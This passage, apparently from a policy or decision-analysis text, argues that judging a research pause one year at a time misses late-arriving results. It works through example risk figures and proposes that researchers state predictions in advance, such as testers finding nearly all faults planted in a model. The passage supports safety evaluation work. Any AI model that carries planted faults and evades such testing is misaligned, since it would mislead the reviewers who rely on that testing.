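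Looking only one year ahead gives the wrong answer when research takes longer to produce results. Suppose the first year of a new approach lowers the risk only from 20 to 19 per cent, but the second lowers it to 7. The first year removes 1 point of risk but adds 2.9, so the one-year test rules out any pause. Yet a two-year pause would lower the overall risk to 14.6 per cent. Reviewers who expect late results should calculate the overall risk for several pause lengths and choose the one with the lowest risk.

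This makes it easy to ask for one more year indefinitely, since a breakthrough can always be a year away. Researchers who want extra time for late results should say beforehand what they expect to show and by when. For a project like this one, they might predict after the first year that, within 12 months, a new method will let testers find nearly all the faults planted in a model. If it doesn't, the reviewers should lower their estimate of what another year would achieve before deciding whether to extend the pause again.
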